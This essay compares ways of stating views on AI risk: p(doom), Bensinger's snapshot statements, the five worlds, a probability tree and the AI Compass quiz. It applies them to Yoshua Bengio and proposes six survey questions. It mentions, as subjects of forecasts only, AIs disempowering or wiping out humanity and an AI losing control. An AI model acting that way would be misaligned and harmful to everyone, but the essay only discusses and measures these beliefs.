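In *AI Views Snapshots*, Bensinger (2023) complained that arguments on Twitter were mostly about which tribe someone belonged to. He made an image with a dozen statements and invited people to mark how likely each one was. They could also mark which answers they thought a reasonable, informed person might give.

Many of the statements involve "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People estimate how likely it is to exist by 2035 and by 2100. They also estimate how likely it is that AIs would be *able* to disempower humanity within ten years of STEM+ AI's arrival, and how likely it is that they *would*. Two people could state the same p(doom) for different reasons. One who gives 90% for "able" and 5% for "would" trusts AI's goals or our safeguards, while one who gives 5% for both doubts AI's power.

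Other statements are about values and governments. One is that if AI wiped out humanity and colonised the universe, the future would go about as well as if humans had survived. Dee and Wes, who gave identical forecasts but disagreed about AI successors, would differ only on that statement.

Several answers together can also reveal an apparent contradiction. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, thought STEM+ AI would exist by 2035 but not by 2100. When a reader asked whether that was a contradiction, Tang explained that human scientists would improve so much by 2100 that the AI would no longer beat the best of them. Another reader saw at once that their biggest disagreements with Tang were about whether researchers would solve alignment in time and whether governments would be reasonable, and asked about those.

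More questions also mean more chances to misread one. The statement that the first STEM+ AI will disempower humanity within three months combines how fast AI will advance with whether it will be hostile, so a low answer could reflect either. The statement about replacement is even easier to misread. Suppose the AI future has a 1% chance of being great, the human future has a 40% chance, and each is otherwise mediocre. Someone who takes the statement to be about how the two futures turn out should answer about 60% (1% + 99% × 60%), because the AI future does at least as well whenever it is great or both are mediocre. Someone who takes it to be about which prospect is better should answer close to zero, because the AI future is much less likely to be great.

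### Five named futures

In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak describe five futures without giving any of them a probability. They consider what regulation could do in each.

| World | What happens | Role of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI runs out of steam and disappoints, as nuclear power did | Not very important |
| Futurama | AI is as big as the industrial revolution, stays a tool and does mostly good | Spread access and keep power from concentrating |
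| AI-Dystopia | The technology is similar, but it brings surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny rich elite | The rules for Futurama are meant to prevent this |
| Singularia | AIs far surpass us and treat us like benevolent gods | Superfluous, except perhaps to speed AI up |
| Paperclipalypse | AIs far surpass us and wipe us out | Perhaps only a worldwide ban backed by force would help |

A single line from doom to bloom puts AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse near each other because both are bad. But people who fear AI-Dystopia want to spread AI more widely, while people who fear Paperclipalypse want to stop anyone from having it. One reader noticed that one camp in the AI debate argues about Futurama and AI-Dystopia while the other argues about Singularia and Paperclipalypse, and was not surprised that they never agree.

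The worlds are easy to remember, but they mix forecasts with values. Aaronson and Barak admit that some people could call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. One reader would have separated the last two worlds by whether somebody, human or not, had a joyful life, which mattered more to him or her than whether humans survived. Yudkowsky, who is at the far doom end of Doom or Bloom, has an exceptionally ambitious idea of a good future. He wrote in the comments that he wants to fill every available galaxy with "intelligent life that knows happiness and empathy for other life".

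### A tree of assumptions

A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, where volunteers work on research projects together, built a website that splits p(doom) into parts. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues describe it in *We made a map of the doom debate*. Users first choose an event, such as "everyone dies", and a period, such as 30 years. They can also say whether they are giving their inside or outside view.

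The tree then splits the future four times. The first split is whether AI makes the event more likely. If it does, the second is whether most of the danger comes from one AI or from several. If it comes from one, the third is whether that AI has any model of the catastrophe it might cause. If it has, the fourth is whether it expects the catastrophe to happen. According to the follow-up to *We made a map of the doom debate*, the branches at each split must not overlap and must add up to 100%.

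The total chance of the event is the sum of its chances in each branch, weighted by how likely each branch is. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that AI makes the event more likely, and that the event has a 30% chance of happening if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Their total is then 60% × 30% + 40% × 5%, or 20%.

The website also shows which answers affect the total most. If this person raised the 30% by ten points, the total would rise by six points, but raising the 60% by ten points would add only two and a half. They would therefore do better to study how dangerous AI could be than whether it adds to the danger at all.

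Another feature compares two people and calculates how much each person's estimate of doom would change if they adopted one of the other's answers. Agreeing on one answer can move their estimates further apart. Lea and Omar both put the chance of doom at 10%, although Omar doubts that anyone will build AGI. If Lea convinced him only that AGI would be as safe as she thinks, his estimate would drop to 2%.

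Before building the tree, Herrington and the others had hardly considered that a powerful AI with good intentions might cause a catastrophe by mistake. Building it led them to think this much more likely. They compare us to chimpanzees who assume that a species able to reach the moon would never be stupid enough to change its own climate.

One reader wanted branches on how fast AI will advance, whether today's alignment methods will keep working and whether governments will take extinction seriously. Another thought the last two splits were irrelevant to forecasting. Herrington conceded that parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

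Another problem is that the tree's reset button sets every value to 50%, so someone who then changes only the probabilities of the branches, and not the danger within each one, will always get a p(doom) of 50%. The tree also covers only the doom half of the scale.

In *are we locked into P(doom)*, a member of the team raises the deeper objection that many nodes in such trees are disputes about definitions, such as whether indifference to humans counts as misalignment, and that probabilities for them are "just intuitions cosplaying in mathematical structure". The essay starts instead from what makes the world vulnerable. It multiplies three probabilities: that dangerous conditions can change, that AI is powerful enough to change them, and that things get worse faster than people can correct them.

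This is a useful reminder that harm depends on the world as well as the AI. But dangerous conditions can obviously change, so the first factor is close to 100% and adds little information. Multiplying the factors also works only if each probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. And the essay counts existing recommendation algorithms as harmful AI, so its "doom" is a different event from the one whose probability most people estimate.

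### Quizzes and archetypes

The AI Compass quiz has 30 archetypes, each with a "patron saint". Alvy (2026), in *Un test de 15 preguntas sobre cómo ves la IA actual*, lists Ed Zitron for the sceptic, Marc Andreessen for the optimist and Yudkowsky for Cassandra, the prophet nobody believed. One axis runs from overhyped to transformative, which separates Zitron from people who expect superintelligence, whereas a single doom-versus-bloom scale could place them together. Alvy liked that the quiz doesn't label anyone as simply for or against AI.

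Willison took the quiz and got himself as patron saint, which is encouraging but is only one case. In disassociated's *Use the AI compass to chart your AI archetype* (2026), the writer came out as "The True Believer" and did not entirely agree. Imperfect's *graham-pilled toward ai* reports scores of +4.3 for impact and +4.9 for valence, and the label "The Venture Capitalist". The blogger thought the description lost some nuance. The two scores are probably more informative than the label, which could suggest that the blogger is an investor.

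Some people complained about the questions. One thought that AI might be conscious but that this wouldn't change how people treat it, and found no option for that view. Another said that most answers ran from good to bad, with no room for resignation or indifference, and that the quiz confused what people predict with what they approve of. It was also unclear how the maker had placed the saints. One reader thought that Matthew Yglesias, the saint of people who expect a small rise in productivity, expects a much larger one. FlowingData, a site about charts, suspected that AI had made both the quiz and its classifications.

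Other quizzes use different axes. Imperfect's *ai compass tests* describes one with 20 questions that plots how dangerous AI is against how well institutions will handle it. Another has 40 questions and plots concern about safety against a preference for open or closed models. Only the second would clearly separate Amodei from Armin Ronacher, who wants open models. Neither has an axis for Zitron's doubts about AI's power. A person with the same opinions can therefore be placed near different people on each chart.

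### Where the tools put Bengio

Yoshua Bengio is a good test because he has published a number and some of the reasoning behind it, and Faggella has placed him on the matrix. The other entries in the table are guesses at how he would answer.

| Tool | What it would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Doom or Bloom | Tenth from the doom end, between Ryan Greenblatt and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith | What he expects and what he wants |
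| p(doom) | 20% in 2023 | When, and on what condition |
| Two signs | Little time, but a problem that researchers can solve | The danger from people who misuse AI |
| Faggella's matrix | He wants countries to coordinate and is open to a gradual move beyond humans | How likely he thinks catastrophe is |
| Snapshot | Separate odds for powerful AI and for disaster if it arrives | His reasons |
| Five worlds | The world he thinks likeliest | The risk of all the others |
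| Tree | Whether he fears one AI or many | What he hopes for |
| AI Compass | He thinks AI is transformative | How his remedy differs from Yudkowsky's |

The five worlds lose the most information about Bengio's view if he has to choose only one. At 20%, Paperclipalypse probably wouldn't be his likeliest world, so he would be classified the same way as someone who gives it no chance. To show his worry, he would have to give a probability for each of the five.

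Bengio's 2023 reasoning would only roughly fill in two lines of a snapshot. His 50% was for human-level AI, but Bensinger's statement requires AI that beats the best scientists. His estimate for disaster also included human misuse of AI, while Bensinger's statement is about what AIs do. The figures may also be out of date, since Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, described recent cybersecurity incidents as a real-world preview of losing control of AI.

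The number "20%" and the matrix position "B2" together show that he sees a serious risk, wants international coordination and doesn't insist that humans remain the most intelligent beings forever. We couldn't infer any one of these views from the other two.

### What extra questions cost

Longer questionnaires may put off fewer people than one would expect. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page. But they were answering about their own field, and casual visitors to a website are likely to be less patient. The AI Compass went from 29 questions to 15.

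More numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) set out all his assumptions so that others could challenge them, and said he wasn't confident in the answer. But the title gives three significant figures, and Christiano thought his own estimates deserved half of one. Multiplication easily produces such figures. For example, 30% × 23% × 40% is exactly 2.76%, though these aren't Robins's own steps. If each of the three could be off by a fifth in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.8%.

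To deal with this, the tree lets users enter ranges. One setting combines all the highest values and, separately, all the lowest. Another gives a narrower range by assuming that the errors are independent and so partly cancel out. Herrington and colleagues generally recommend the second setting. That range will be too narrow for anyone whose answers all come from one general mood, because their errors would lean the same way.

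Detailed results are also hard to remember and pass on. The *Singularity Possibilities Map* has about 20 questions and leads to one of 28 futures, including "The Precarious Mosaic" and "The Fragile Mosaic". Few people who get one of these two will remember a month later which it was, and fewer will know what a friend's result means. "B2" is shorter, but it means nothing to people who haven't seen the matrix. p(doom) is popular largely because anyone can repeat it, though people often repeat it incorrectly.

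### Six questions

Six questions would be enough to repair most of the scale's failures.

| Topic | Question | Failure it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What is the chance that AI causes human extinction? What is the chance that humans survive but permanently lose control? | Ball and Tegmark gave numbers for different events, and Christiano could be at 11% or 46% |
| Date | What are those chances by 2036, and by 2100? | Rosa and Theo agree about the next ten years and disagree about the century |
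| Condition | What is the chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100? What would your figures for 2100 be if they do? | Lea and Omar have the same p(doom) for opposite reasons |
| Size of change | Without such a catastrophe, how much will AI have changed life by 2100, and for better or worse? | Zitron lands beside people who expect superintelligence, and Fay beside Hugo |
| Valued outcomes | Compared with today, how good would abundance run by humans be? Benevolent rule by AI? Replacement by AI successors? What risk of extinction would you accept to get your favourite? | Dee and Wes share a forecast but not a verdict, and Kit would take a risk that Jo refuses |
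| Policy | Should governments speed up, allow, slow or ban work on superintelligence, and who should decide when it goes ahead? | Amodei and Ronacher share worries but want opposite remedies |

Asking about acceptable risk avoids the problem that Jo's and Kit's scores have no common unit. The highest risk each would accept is a probability, so Jo's 10% is lower than Kit's 50%. The two figures can be compared directly if Jo and Kit have the same favourite future in mind.

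An interviewer can also check the answers against each other. If a woman sees an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence and a 50% chance of extinction if they do, her overall figure for extinction by 2100 must be at least 40%. If she says 10%, she has either misunderstood a question or not thought it through, and the interviewer can ask which answer she wants to change. Every question also needs a "don't know" option for people like Ida.

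Six questions require about fifteen answers, which is too many for small talk. They also leave out people's reasons, so Faggella's habit of asking what led someone to an answer remains useful. But the answers to three of the six can fit into one sentence. One LessWrong user put the chance that any human will be alive in 100 years at 7%, and said it would be 98% if all AI research somehow stopped. Listeners learn the event, the date and the condition, and can make a good guess about the user's view on policy.
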